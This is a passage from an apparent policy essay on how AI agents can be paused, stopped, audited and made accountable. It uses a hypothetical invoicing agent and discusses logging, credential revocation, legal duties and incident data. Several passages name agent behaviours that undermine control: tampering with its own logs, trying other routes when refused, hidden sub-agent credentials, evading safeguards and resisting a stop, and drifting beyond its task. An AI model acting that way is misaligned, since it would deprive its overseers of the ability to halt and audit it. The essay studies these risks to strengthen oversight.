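Comparing the amounts in these records shows where $90 became $900. If the price list the agent read already contained $900, the mistake was there before the agent started. If the list contained $90 and the model requested an invoice for $900, the model made the error. If the model requested $90 but the email contains $900, the sending routine changed the amount. The email and payments companies would have the same records in all three cases.

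The approval is the hardest part to establish. Wang and colleagues compared 16 studies of agent logging and found that systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record the permissions behind an action. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Auditable Agents* that a missing entry can mean either that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary. OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval in its default mode, so the firm would also need a record of which mode was on that morning.

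### Matching records from different companies

The records need a shared identifier because timestamps alone won't match them reliably. The agent sends an invoice every three seconds, so if the rented machine's clock is three seconds behind the email company's, each invoice in the machine's records will appear to match the previous invoice in the email company's.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing conventions for AI agents. Software that follows them records each operation as a "span", a timed record that can link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields that identify the agent, the conversation and the model's response. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds an identifier for each tool call. An investigator can use the response identifier to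 match the scaffold's records with the provider's, and the tool-call identifier to match the model's request with the action that followed.

The email and payments companies don't receive these identifiers unless the firm sends them. The firm's invoicing tool could save the tool-call identifier with each queued invoice, and the sending routine could copy it into the payment's reference field. An auditor could then trace the $900 payment to one request from the model.

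OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in a span may differ from the actual one, because software can reach several companies' models through the same interface. After failover to a second provider, the scaffold's trace might still name the first. The gateway's log should show which one answered.

The agent conventions still have "Development" status, so their fields may change. The software company TinyFish objects in *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* that the conventions have no field for a human approval and no way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. A firm can add its own field, but other companies' software won't recognise it.

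Bengio and colleagues ask an agent's developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents to keep the records consistent across organisations. The invented firm has to do the last two jobs with ten people and no logging specialist. The scaffold's maintainers could make this much easier by having it create and pass on identifiers by default.

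### If logging was off, or only partly on

An operator can turn on tracing and still not record the price on an invoice. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With these defaults, the firm could learn that its agent called the invoicing tool 200 times, and when, but not the recipients or amounts.

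If the firm had no trace or transcript, it would still have the sent emails and payment records, which it could compare with its price list to correct every wrong invoice. But it would probably have no evidence of who gave the instruction or whether anyone approved it, unless the model provider still had the conversation.

Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events a log contains. Suppose a firm requires its owner to approve every invoice over $500. If the log has no approval field, nobody can tell from it whether a $900 invoice complied, and nobody can recover the field afterwards.

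Nian and colleagues tried to recover some missing information from agents' output. Their method hides statistical signals in the text a model generates, so that an auditor can work out which of several agents wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in tests with four to six agents, but its agent-level accuracy was only about 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers. The method wouldn't help the invented firm, which has one agent and wants to know who instructed it.

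### Who could alter a log

An agent may be able to change the records used to audit it. OpenClaw only adds entries to its transcript, but it stores them in an ordinary database file. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could probably edit that file, as could an intruder or an employee with the same access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's NCCoE has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

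Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels:

1. Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
2. The log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
3. The log is hash-chained: each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one. If someone changes the amount in entry 60, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 61.
4. The log is signed, so an outsider can verify it without trusting the system that produced it.

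Someone who controls a whole hash-chained log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the firm should also keep the latest hash somewhere else. A signature is useless if the signing key is on the agent's machine, where an intruder could use it to sign false entries.

Checking and recording tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checked each call before it ran and wrote a signed, hash-chained record, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At 20 calls a minute, that is about a sixth of a second. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection of this kind.

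The firm can also send each log entry to a separate storage account where the rented machine can add records but not delete them, so the log would survive even if someone deleted the machine. Anthropic is testing a feature that exports OpenTelemetry data to a service of the customer's choice.

None of these protections ensures that an entry is accurate. If the scaffold recorded an email as sent when it had bounced, a signature would preserve the mistake. The receiving services' records are a useful check because neither the agent nor the firm can normally rewrite the payments company's history of a transaction.

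### Privacy and narrower records

Audits would be easier if model providers kept everything for years, but the firm's customers would lose privacy. The scaffold keeps resending the conversation, so the first customer's name, address and bill may reach the provider dozens of times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log is itself a valuable target for attackers.

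Some large customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for Fable 5. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that a new arrangement, announced with Fable 5.1 in September, lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies, while Anthropic's systems check it for misuse. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says its version can protect customers as well as zero retention does. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased rollout starting in autumn 2026.

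Keeping the records with the operator is better for customers' privacy, but it makes an outside investigator more dependent on the operator, who may have a reason to delete them.

A record much narrower than full conversation logs is often enough for an audit. To show that it suspended a firm's account, a provider needs to record only the account, the time of the block and the times of any later requests, not the prompts. A legal duty to preserve telemetry, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, could distinguish these event records from the content of conversations. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers without routinely storing customers' prompts and replies.

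Event records alone wouldn't show how $90 became $900, so someone has to keep the content until customers have had time to complain. The firm is the natural choice, since it already has its customers' details. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The firm could then restrict access to the invoices and delete them sooner than the event records.

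### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation.

Both providers and deployers must keep these logs. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider may not be the company that runs the model. DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* reproduces the rule that providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). A firm that assembles a high-risk agent for its own use might count as both a provider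 and a deployer.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

FireTail, a security company, believes that most businesses using AI will have to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues more cautiously say that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Their reading fits the Act better, because the classification depends largely on what a system is for. The high-risk rules probably don't cover the firm's invoicing agent, but they would probably cover an agent built from the same parts to rank job applicants.

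The firm could not rely on its model provider's 30-day logs to meet the six-month minimum for keeping a hiring agent's logs. Even a complete six-month log might not show who approved a rejection. Article 12 has no general rule on recording approvals, and it requires a record of who verified a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

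## What keeps running when one layer stops

Suppose that at 9:00 all 200 wrong invoices are in the hypothetical firm's queue and the sending routine has just started. The agent's three access tokens are valid until 10:00. The agent has also scheduled two jobs with outside companies. The payments company will send payment reminders at 17:00, and the code repository runs a software test every night. One party now stops one layer, and nobody else acts.

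| Stop at 9:00 | What ends at once | By 9:10 | By 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model provider revokes the firm's key | That provider's replies | All 200 invoices have gone out, and the second provider's model is making new decisions | The scaffold has renewed its tokens, and the agent is working as before |
| The operator halts the scaffold and its sending routine | New decisions and new emails | At most one invoice has gone out | The access tokens have expired, but the refresh tokens still work |
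| The owner revokes all the agent's tokens | Actions at any service that looks up each token | No invoices have gone out, or all 200 if the email company accepts self-contained tokens | No token works, and the agent has spent $24 on model calls |
| The email company freezes the account | All email from that account | No invoices have gone out, and the routine keeps retrying | The agent is still changing code and creating payment requests |
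| The cloud company shuts down the machine | The loop, the routine and everything else on the machine | At most one invoice has gone out | The access tokens have expired, but a copy of the scaffold elsewhere could get new ones |

Cutting off the model does not affect the queue, whether one provider denies the firm access or both do. With failover, the loop also recovers, perhaps within a minute, and can add more invoices. Without failover, the firm loses one way of catching the mistake, since a model that detected the wrong prices could have sent the scaffold a command to empty the queue.

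Halting the scaffold works much better, though an action may still take effect afterwards. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that no framework's stop controls fully did what they appear to do. An action could take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled or timed out, and resuming a paused run could repeat an action. The frameworks failed in different places, so better designs are possible. Khan did not test OpenClaw or Hermes. At the firm, a fault like this might send one more invoice after the owner sees "stopped", or send a customer the same invoice twice when work resumes.

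An owner can revoke only the credentials they know about. An agent that can administer the code repository may have created a second key there, or given one to a sub-agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal kill switch based on contracts, would make revoking a credential also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. If a service doesn't track which keys were derived from which, the owner has to find the extra keys by hand.

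The email company's freeze only delays the invoices, as a firewall rule would. They will go out when the company lifts the freeze, unless someone empties the queue first.

Shutting down the machine stops the most at once, but jobs left elsewhere keep running. At 17:00 the payments company will still send reminders about invoices that the customers never received. Revoking the payments token might not prevent this either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. If the payments company checks only when it accepts a request, revoking the token at 9:00 has no effect on reminders it accepted at 8:30, and someone has to cancel them separately.

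### Pausing, throttling and auditing at each layer

| Layer | Pause | Throttle | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Blocks new decisions, but the queue runs on | Slows decisions, but not queued work | Prompts and replies, often for 30 days or less |
| Gateway | Blocks every model behind it, but the queue runs on | Limits model calls and spending across providers | Which model answered, when and at what cost |
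| Scaffold | Can hold the loop, the queue and the agent's state | Can slow the sending itself | The fullest record, though the agent may be able to change it |
| Credentials | No real pause, because the owner has to grant access again | None; narrow scopes limit what an agent does, not how fast | When the issuer granted and withdrew access |
| Receiving service | Can hold messages or payments | Can limit one account's rate | What the agent did there, but not why |
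| Host | Can freeze the whole machine with its memory | Slows everything on the machine | Programs and connections, but not the content of encrypted traffic |

Only the scaffold and the email company can slow the invoices without slowing the agent's other work. The operator controls the scaffold, so an outsider's least damaging way to pause the invoices is to go to the email company.

### A safe order for stopping

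A complete stop requires several of these controls, applied in the right order. Suppose the owner notices the problem at 9:03, when 60 invoices have gone out and 140 remain.

1. Block new actions. The owner pauses the sending routine and then the loop. Each minute of delay lets out 20 more invoices.
2. Revoke access. The owner revokes the refresh tokens, the access tokens and the agent's key at the gateway, so that neither a restarted scaffold nor a stray copy can act.
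3. Preserve state and records. The owner freezes the machine, copies its memory and disk, and asks the outside companies to keep their logs.
4. Shut down. The owner cancels the scheduled jobs, including the 17:00 reminders, ends the remaining processes and only then gives up the machine.

Blocking comes before revoking because a self-contained token can keep working for most of an hour after it is revoked, and because a running agent that is refused may try another route. Revoking comes before copying because copying can take a while, and the tokens would still work in the meantime. Revoking first also means the saved memory contains only revoked tokens. Shutting down comes last because it erases the memory.

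Published advice is similar. For an agent that is misusing its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends disabling the tools or making them read-only, then revoking the tokens. It says containment should be reversible and should stop ongoing harm first. An early draft of a playbook for investigators, from AI Investigations, recommends starting with revocation ("Cut the hands, not the brain"), then suspending the process without killing it. It advises investigators to save whatever will vanish soonest, starting with the live session and the memory, and to wait before asking the agent to explain its actions, because its answer will contaminate the record.

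Revoking first is better if the owner can't reach the scaffold or suspects an intruder controls it. For an ordinary malfunction, pausing first is quicker and easy to undo if the prices turn out to be right.

The stop doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends "selective shutdown", isolating and stopping only the affected components while people take over their work. The firm could write its urgent invoices by hand and leave the code work running. Bengio and colleagues ask deployers to set thresholds for intervening, in proportion to how severe the fault is. If the firm had set its sending routine to pause after 50 invoices in an hour, the routine would have paused halfway through the third minute, even with nobody watching, and left 150 invoices unsent.

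### When an abrupt halt does harm

Suppose each invoice takes three steps of about a second each. The routine creates a payment request at the payments company, marks the customer as billed in the firm's accounts, and emails the customer. If someone cuts the power after the first step, the accounts still show the customer as unbilled, and a restarted routine may bill them twice. If the power goes after the second step, the accounts show a bill that the customer never received. Zhu and colleagues start from a similar case and add that when a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the other company failed to act, acted, or is still about to act.

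The firm sends one invoice at a time, so an abrupt halt leaves at most one unfinished. Letting it finish takes up to three seconds and sends a customer one more wrong invoice. The owner's choice between the two makes little difference. But if 50 sub-agents are each partway through a bank transfer, an abrupt halt leaves 50 transfers that someone has to check.

Makers of industrial machinery have long distinguished between these kinds of stop. *Stop Categories*, a section of Universal Robots' manual, summarises the three in the standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, which Schneider Electric calls an "uncontrolled stop". Category 1 stops the machine in an orderly way and then removes power. Category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. For an agent, killing the machine is like category 0, finishing the current invoice and then ending the process is like category 1,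 and pausing with the state intact is like category 2.

An abrupt stop can also cause harm that the running system was preventing. In a chemical plant, Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so trained operators shut it down in a set sequence. Perez also describes the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where firefighters responding to a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, so the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. On a much smaller scale, if the firm's agent has ten minutes to cancel a mistaken payment, killing the agent before it does so lets the payment go through.

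An abrupt halt is still right when each second the agent keeps running would do more damage than an unfinished step, as when it is deleting files. In other cases a controlled stop is usually better, but it depends on the scaffold carrying out the stop command. So the firm could give the scaffold ten seconds to finish the current invoice and then kill the process.

Someone then has to repair whatever remains half done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a database technique called a saga, which breaks a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. For an invoice, the firm would cancel the payment request, correct the accounts and email an apology. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that current systems fall furthest short of its design on rollback. Rollback is especially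 hard when several agents' actions are interleaved.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can stop correctly and log an error but still fail the user by leaving them with an unfinished task. To trigger a repair, the system has to tell every branch of the work that the action has ended. Sagas, which undo completed steps through compensating actions, can't undo irreversible ones, so the paper proposes that the system present the user with a decision in those cases. Running the task again is unsafe because an agent restored from a saved state may write a slightly different request the second time, and a service that filters out only exact duplicates may accept both.

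Agents are not very good at this kind of recovery on their own. Zhu and colleagues gave two models the available evidence about interrupted work in simulated tasks. In 9 of 58 cases, the models reached a completion that the researchers could certify as safe. The number rose to 30 when a planning program also recommended each next step. Because almost half the cases still ended without a certified completion, the firm should have a person check the unfinished invoice before the agent resumes.

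### Four questions and six ways to fail

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a machine must specify what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. At an escalator, one person can meet all four requirements, because anyone nearby can see the danger and is allowed to press the button.

For the firm's agent, the answers involve different people. The email company can stop the invoices, and its contract probably allows it to, but a customer who agreed to pay $90 and receives a bill for $900 may have the best evidence and no way to stop them.

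Perez also sets out six scenarios, each of which defeats a stop in a different way:

- An agent raising cash sells investments faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the sales is slow and costly.
- An agent lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account.
- An agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent does not bring the water back for days.
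- A system gets around a model's safeguards to cause a catastrophe. Evidence for stopping it may grow scarcer as the danger rises, and the system may resist.
- An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, none of which seems to justify a stop.
- A pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require another attempt. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around.

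In the last of these, the control works and the person is authorized to use it but doesn't. Perez gives an example from a station near Boston in February 2026, where for more than twenty minutes riders passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but a firm could cheaply do the same by showing all ten employees how to pause the agent.

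### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

To find out how often people stop harmful AI in practice, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Without seeing the other's answers, each model recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

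In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, infrastructure providers, regulators or courts, and only 32 from a technical cutoff in the system itself. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

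For agentic systems the pattern was reversed, with 5 legal gaps and 30 technical ones. Of the technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, so the totals don't show that agents mostly need better off-switches. A car that can't detect a truck in its path needs technology that someone still has to invent, whereas the hypothetical firm can already end its agent's process. Six cases are too few to tell whether legal or technical gaps are more common among agents like the firm's.

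The finding about legal authority is also less secure than it looks, because it depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify as legal gaps any harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of them that way, since nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance.

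In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules fixed beforehand, most of which worked against the article's thesis. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake.

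The 80% figure is not the rate at which people fail to stop harmful systems. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as unstopped although it was over in moments. The database also depends on public reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these leave out private records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before most of today's agents existed. People also seldom report a stop that works. If the firm's owner paused the queue at 9:03 and phoned the 60 customers who had already received an invoice, the incident would probably never reach the database.

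## Dividing duties by control: shared responsibility in cloud computing

In 340 of the incidents that Perez examined, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. A law could create a duty to stop the system, but lawmakers would have to decide who has that duty. Cloud companies have long faced a similar question about security, because neither they nor their customers control everything on a rented machine. They use a practice called shared responsibility, in which each party secures the parts it controls.

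### How the line moves with the service

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. On a rented virtual machine, AWS protects the building, the hardware and the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The customer updates the operating system on its own virtual machine, secures the programs it installs and sets the rules for the firewall that AWS supplies.

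If the customer uses a storage service such as Amazon S3 instead, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage software. The customer still chooses the encryption options and decides who may open the files. With a finished application, such as an online email program, the provider runs the application too. Microsoft divides the work the same way. It tells customers that they are always responsible for their data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the laptops, phones and other devices they use).

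Some tasks fall to both parties, such as fixing flaws that let intruders take over computers. If the flaw is in the software that runs AWS's physical machines, AWS has to fix it. If it is in the operating system on the hypothetical firm's rented machine, the firm has to install the update. AWS has met its duties under the model even if the firm never does so.

Microsoft argues that businesses running their own machines often leave security work undone because they lack the resources, and that moving to the cloud hands some of this work to a cloud provider that can do it better. So sharing responsibility can improve security as well as settle who is to blame.

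### Versions for AI and agents

For AI, Microsoft divides the work into three layers. The platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application connects the model to data, plugins and other programs. Usage covers what people do with the application, including who has access and what the organisation's rules allow. Security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. For Copilot, its finished assistant, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application, including plugins and safety systems. For Azure AI, where customers build their own applications, it shares responsibility with them for design, tuning and integration.

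Microsoft recommends that organisations start with a finished product and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. The invented firm assembled its own application using models it did not build. Under Microsoft's division, it is responsible for nearly everything outside the two models, including defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). Microsoft's explanation of the layers mostly covers protecting an application from attack and misuse. It leaves open who has to halt an agent that gets prices wrong without having been attacked.

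The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first published in January by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), names five groups: model developers, providers of agent systems, providers of tools, the organisation that deploys the agent, and its users. The deploying organisation remains accountable for what the agent does, and IMDA asks it to design a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

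IMDA advises organisations that rely on outside companies to settle obligations by contract and to check that the companies' products give them enough control, for instance through a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a product falls short, the organisation should find an alternative or give the agent less to do. IMDA updated the framework in May. Law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), reports that the new version separates the responsibilities of companies that provide a platform from those of companies that build systems or apps.

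All of this is voluntary, and the advice about contracts best suits large organisations, because a ten-person firm usually has to accept its suppliers' standard terms. A small firm could more realistically give the agent less to do. It could let the agent draft invoices but not send them, which would also give someone a chance to notice the prices.

### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data. In 2024, thieves signed in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. SecurityWeek reported that the campaign affected about 165 organisations. *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025), by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, names AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander among the victims and puts the thieves' gains at more than $2 million.

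Malware had collected the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that the thieves got in by breaching Snowflake's own systems. According to Malpedia's *UNC5537*, an entry in a catalogue of malware and its users, the compromised accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

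Under shared responsibility, the customers had the duty to protect their accounts. They could have turned on multi-factor authentication, changed old passwords or restricted the networks from which people could sign in. But many probably didn't know their passwords had been stolen. Snowflake ran the sign-in system, so it could presumably see which accounts relied on a password alone. It could also have changed the default once for everybody, whereas 165 organisations each had to notice the problem and fix it.

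The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that customers should understand and carry out their part of the work, and that vendors should make the safe configuration the easiest to use. It adds that whoever designs the sign-in for a data store should plan for users who fail to set up a second factor.

A compulsory second factor would have caused its own problems, because many programs sign in automatically and can't read a code from a phone. Snowflake later accounted for this by requiring multi-factor authentication by default only for human users, in accounts created from October 2024. An agent has the same limitation as those programs, so its owner has to rely on other protections, such as narrow permissions and tokens that expire quickly.

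Assigning someone a duty protects people very little if that person doesn't know there is a problem or can't act on it. Snowflake's customers could have protected their accounts, but many didn't know there was a problem. Open-source maintainers may have the opposite difficulty, since they can know about a bug but can't stop copies that other people are running.

### A rule for placing duties

A better rule for agents is to give the duty to the party that has effective control over the harmful activity, has enough information to know when to act, and can act at the lowest cost. If that party is likely to fail, another party should have a backup duty. The cost criterion has a long history in law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

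Control has to come first when assigning duties, because a party can't carry out a duty over something it doesn't control. The party must also be able to control the harm itself, which a model provider can't do once the invoices are in the queue.

Passing on information is much easier than passing on control. The customer with the $900 bill, for instance, can report it to the firm or the email company. The law can therefore require a party that can stop an agent to accept and answer such reports, even if that party could never have spotted the mistake alone.

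The cost of acting includes the harm to other people, such as a data centre's other customers if its owner cuts the power.

For the invented firm, the rule leads to these duties:

| Party | Duty | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Keep a tested way to pause the loop and the sending routine, and keep the full records | It knows the correct prices and can stop the invoices without stopping anything else |
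| Email and payments companies | As backup, hold an unusual burst or a transaction that someone credibly reports, and alert the firm | They can stop the invoices or payments but don't know the prices |
| Model providers | Refuse the agent's requests when the firm asks or an authority orders it, and record the time | They can stop new decisions but not the queue |
| Cloud company | Freeze the machine, without deleting it, when an authority orders it | It can stop everything on the machine, including harmless work |
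| Maintainers | None to halt running copies | They have no access to them |

The firm needs a backup because its agent runs when no staff are there. If the office is staffed for 40 hours a week and the agent runs for all 168, it is unattended 76% of the time. The firm could program its own sending limit, but a fault in the scaffold might also disable the limit. A hold at the email company doesn't depend on the firm's software.

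Suppose the email company holds a small firm's automated messages after the first 30 in ten minutes. The limit takes effect after a minute and a half, and 170 invoices wait. If the company instead alerted the owner and waited two minutes for an answer before holding anything, another 40 would go out. The email company should hold the messages first, because it can easily release them if the prices turn out to be right, and the customers would then get their invoices only a little late.

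### A hobbyist and a large hosted service

A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on a home computer controls the scaffold, the credentials and the host, and can always pull the plug. The rule therefore gives the hobbyist the main duty, as it does the firm. However, the hobbyist is much more likely to fail. In IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the regulator warns that users have to add safeguards themselves. Among other things, it recommends that they:

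- run the agent on a separate device or cloud machine;
- give it its own accounts;
- keep the real credentials in an intermediary program, which adds them to the agent's requests;
- put the kill switch and the logging where the agent can't change them.

IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. A hobbyist who doesn't know this and restarts the computer to stop a misbehaving agent may erase evidence of what it did.

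Few hobbyists will follow all this advice. If 100,000 of them did, at three hours each, it would take 300,000 hours. Safer defaults would take far less work, as they would have at Snowflake. (What the law can require of the people who choose those defaults is a matter for supply-chain security.) It would be reasonable to expect hobbyists to know how to stop their agents and to keep them away from money. IMDA advises individuals against using the open-source version of OpenClaw for any financial transactions. Beyond that, the backup duties matter more than the hobbyist's own, because an email company or a bank can limit what the agent does to an account even if the hobbyist has set everything up badly.

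The position is almost reversed at a large hosted service. Suppose a company runs agents for 100,000 customers on its own machines, using its own scaffold and a model it buys from someone else. The company should have the main duty because it controls the loops, queues, stored credentials and logs, and customers have only the controls it gives them. It should be able to pause one customer's agent, along with its queue and scheduled jobs, while other customers' agents keep running. If this cost $1 million to build, that would be $10 per customer.

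Customers would keep some duties, much as they do in Microsoft's model. Only the customer knows whether an invoice should be for $90 or $900, so the customer has to decide what the agent may do and check its work. The customer also needs a stop button that works immediately, without having to ask the support team.

The hosted service also needs a backup, because it earns money while its agents are running and a single fault in its software could affect every customer and disable the stop buttons. Email and payments companies could refuse its agents' requests, and the model provider could cut off the whole service in an emergency. A public authority's order would also be much more effective against the service than against hobbyists, because one order could stop 100,000 agents.

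### Should everyone who can stop an agent have to stay able to?

Perez proposes broader legal duties. Whoever controls each of six sites, from the model to the power supply, would have to remain able to stop an agent there and do so when ordered. None of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once.

Perez would also let a public agency order cloud companies, model hosts and similar businesses to interrupt an agent's activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review. Before deployment, a joint plan would bind every party whose cooperation is needed to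 stop the agent.

Perez cites the Conficker worm as evidence that voluntary cooperation is fragile. The worm, a malicious program, began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

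Most of these parties can already stop an agent, so the extra money Perez's proposal requires would go on making the stops more precise, testing them and having someone available at night. Cost is a much stronger objection for processors and electricity, where the stops are either undeveloped or far too broad for a business agent. The duty Perez proposes would be better if it covered those two sites only for models dangerous enough to justify such a broad stop.

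Critics could also object that several parties would be paying to guard against the same accident, but whether this is wasteful depends on whether they tend to fail together. Suppose the firm fails to stop a faulty agent in time in 30% of cases, and the email company in 40%. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in only 12% of cases. But if both wait for the same customer to complain, and the customer never does, the second duty adds nothing. The backup party should therefore have its own way of detecting trouble, such as the email company's count of messages. Duplicate paperwork is harder to defend, since a single incident report shared by all the parties would usually be enough.

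Wrongful stops are a more serious problem. If five parties could each halt the firm's agent, and each did so by mistake once in five years, the firm would lose its agent about once a year. Google's mistaken suspension of Railway shows how much damage one such error can do. Giving more parties the power to stop an agent also gives an impostor more parties to deceive. Perez would require whoever receives a stop command to use a system that the agent can't tamper with to verify who sent it and whether the sender is authorized to order that particular stop.

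That helps with false orders, but not with a company's own mistakes. For those, the law could distinguish stops that are easy to undo from those that aren't. It could protect an email company from liability for holding messages for an hour on reasonable suspicion. If the company freezes the whole account for days, it should have to give reasons, offer a quick appeal and pay for losses the freeze causes after the firm has shown that the invoices were correct.

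Finally, if everyone can stop an agent, each party may wait for another to do it, as the riders at the Boston escalator may have done, and adding parties could make this worse. The remedy is to name who acts first and set a deadline after which the backup must act without asking permission. Perez's joint plan could do this for a large hosted service, which can negotiate with its suppliers and rehearse the plan with them. The invented firm could not realistically get an email company, a cloud company and two model providers to sign a plan for one agent. It would be more practical to require each of those companies to publish what it can stop, how quickly, and whom to contact, so that the firm could put the details on a single page.

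Perez expects some stops to fail anyway and proposes limiting the irreversible changes an agent can make in the meantime. The law would require a delay between the instruction and its final effect for certain actions, except where the delay would be dangerous. Perez would also have institutions keep copies of essential records where agents can't reach them, and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is down.

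A delay before payments become final would especially help the firm's customers, because it works even if nobody notices the fault within ten minutes.

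## What supply-chain security asks of open-source authors and commercial users

Open-source maintainers can't halt the hypothetical firm's agent, but the firm runs their code. Its scaffold uses other people's packages (ready-made pieces of software), and those use more packages, many by people the firm has never heard of. Supply-chain security means tracking all this code, checking where it came from and getting fixes to the people who run it. Since September 2026, EU law has required companies that sell software to do part of this work.

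### What each practice proves

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program and their versions. A firm with such a list can check within minutes whether it uses a package with a newly discovered flaw. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires the list to cover at least the "top-level dependencies", the packages a program uses directly. This may not be enough, because programs also use packages indirectly. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that the gateway package LiteLLM often arrives through agent frameworks such as CrewAI. For a program built on CrewAI, a list of only the top-level dependencies would include CrewAI but not LiteLLM.

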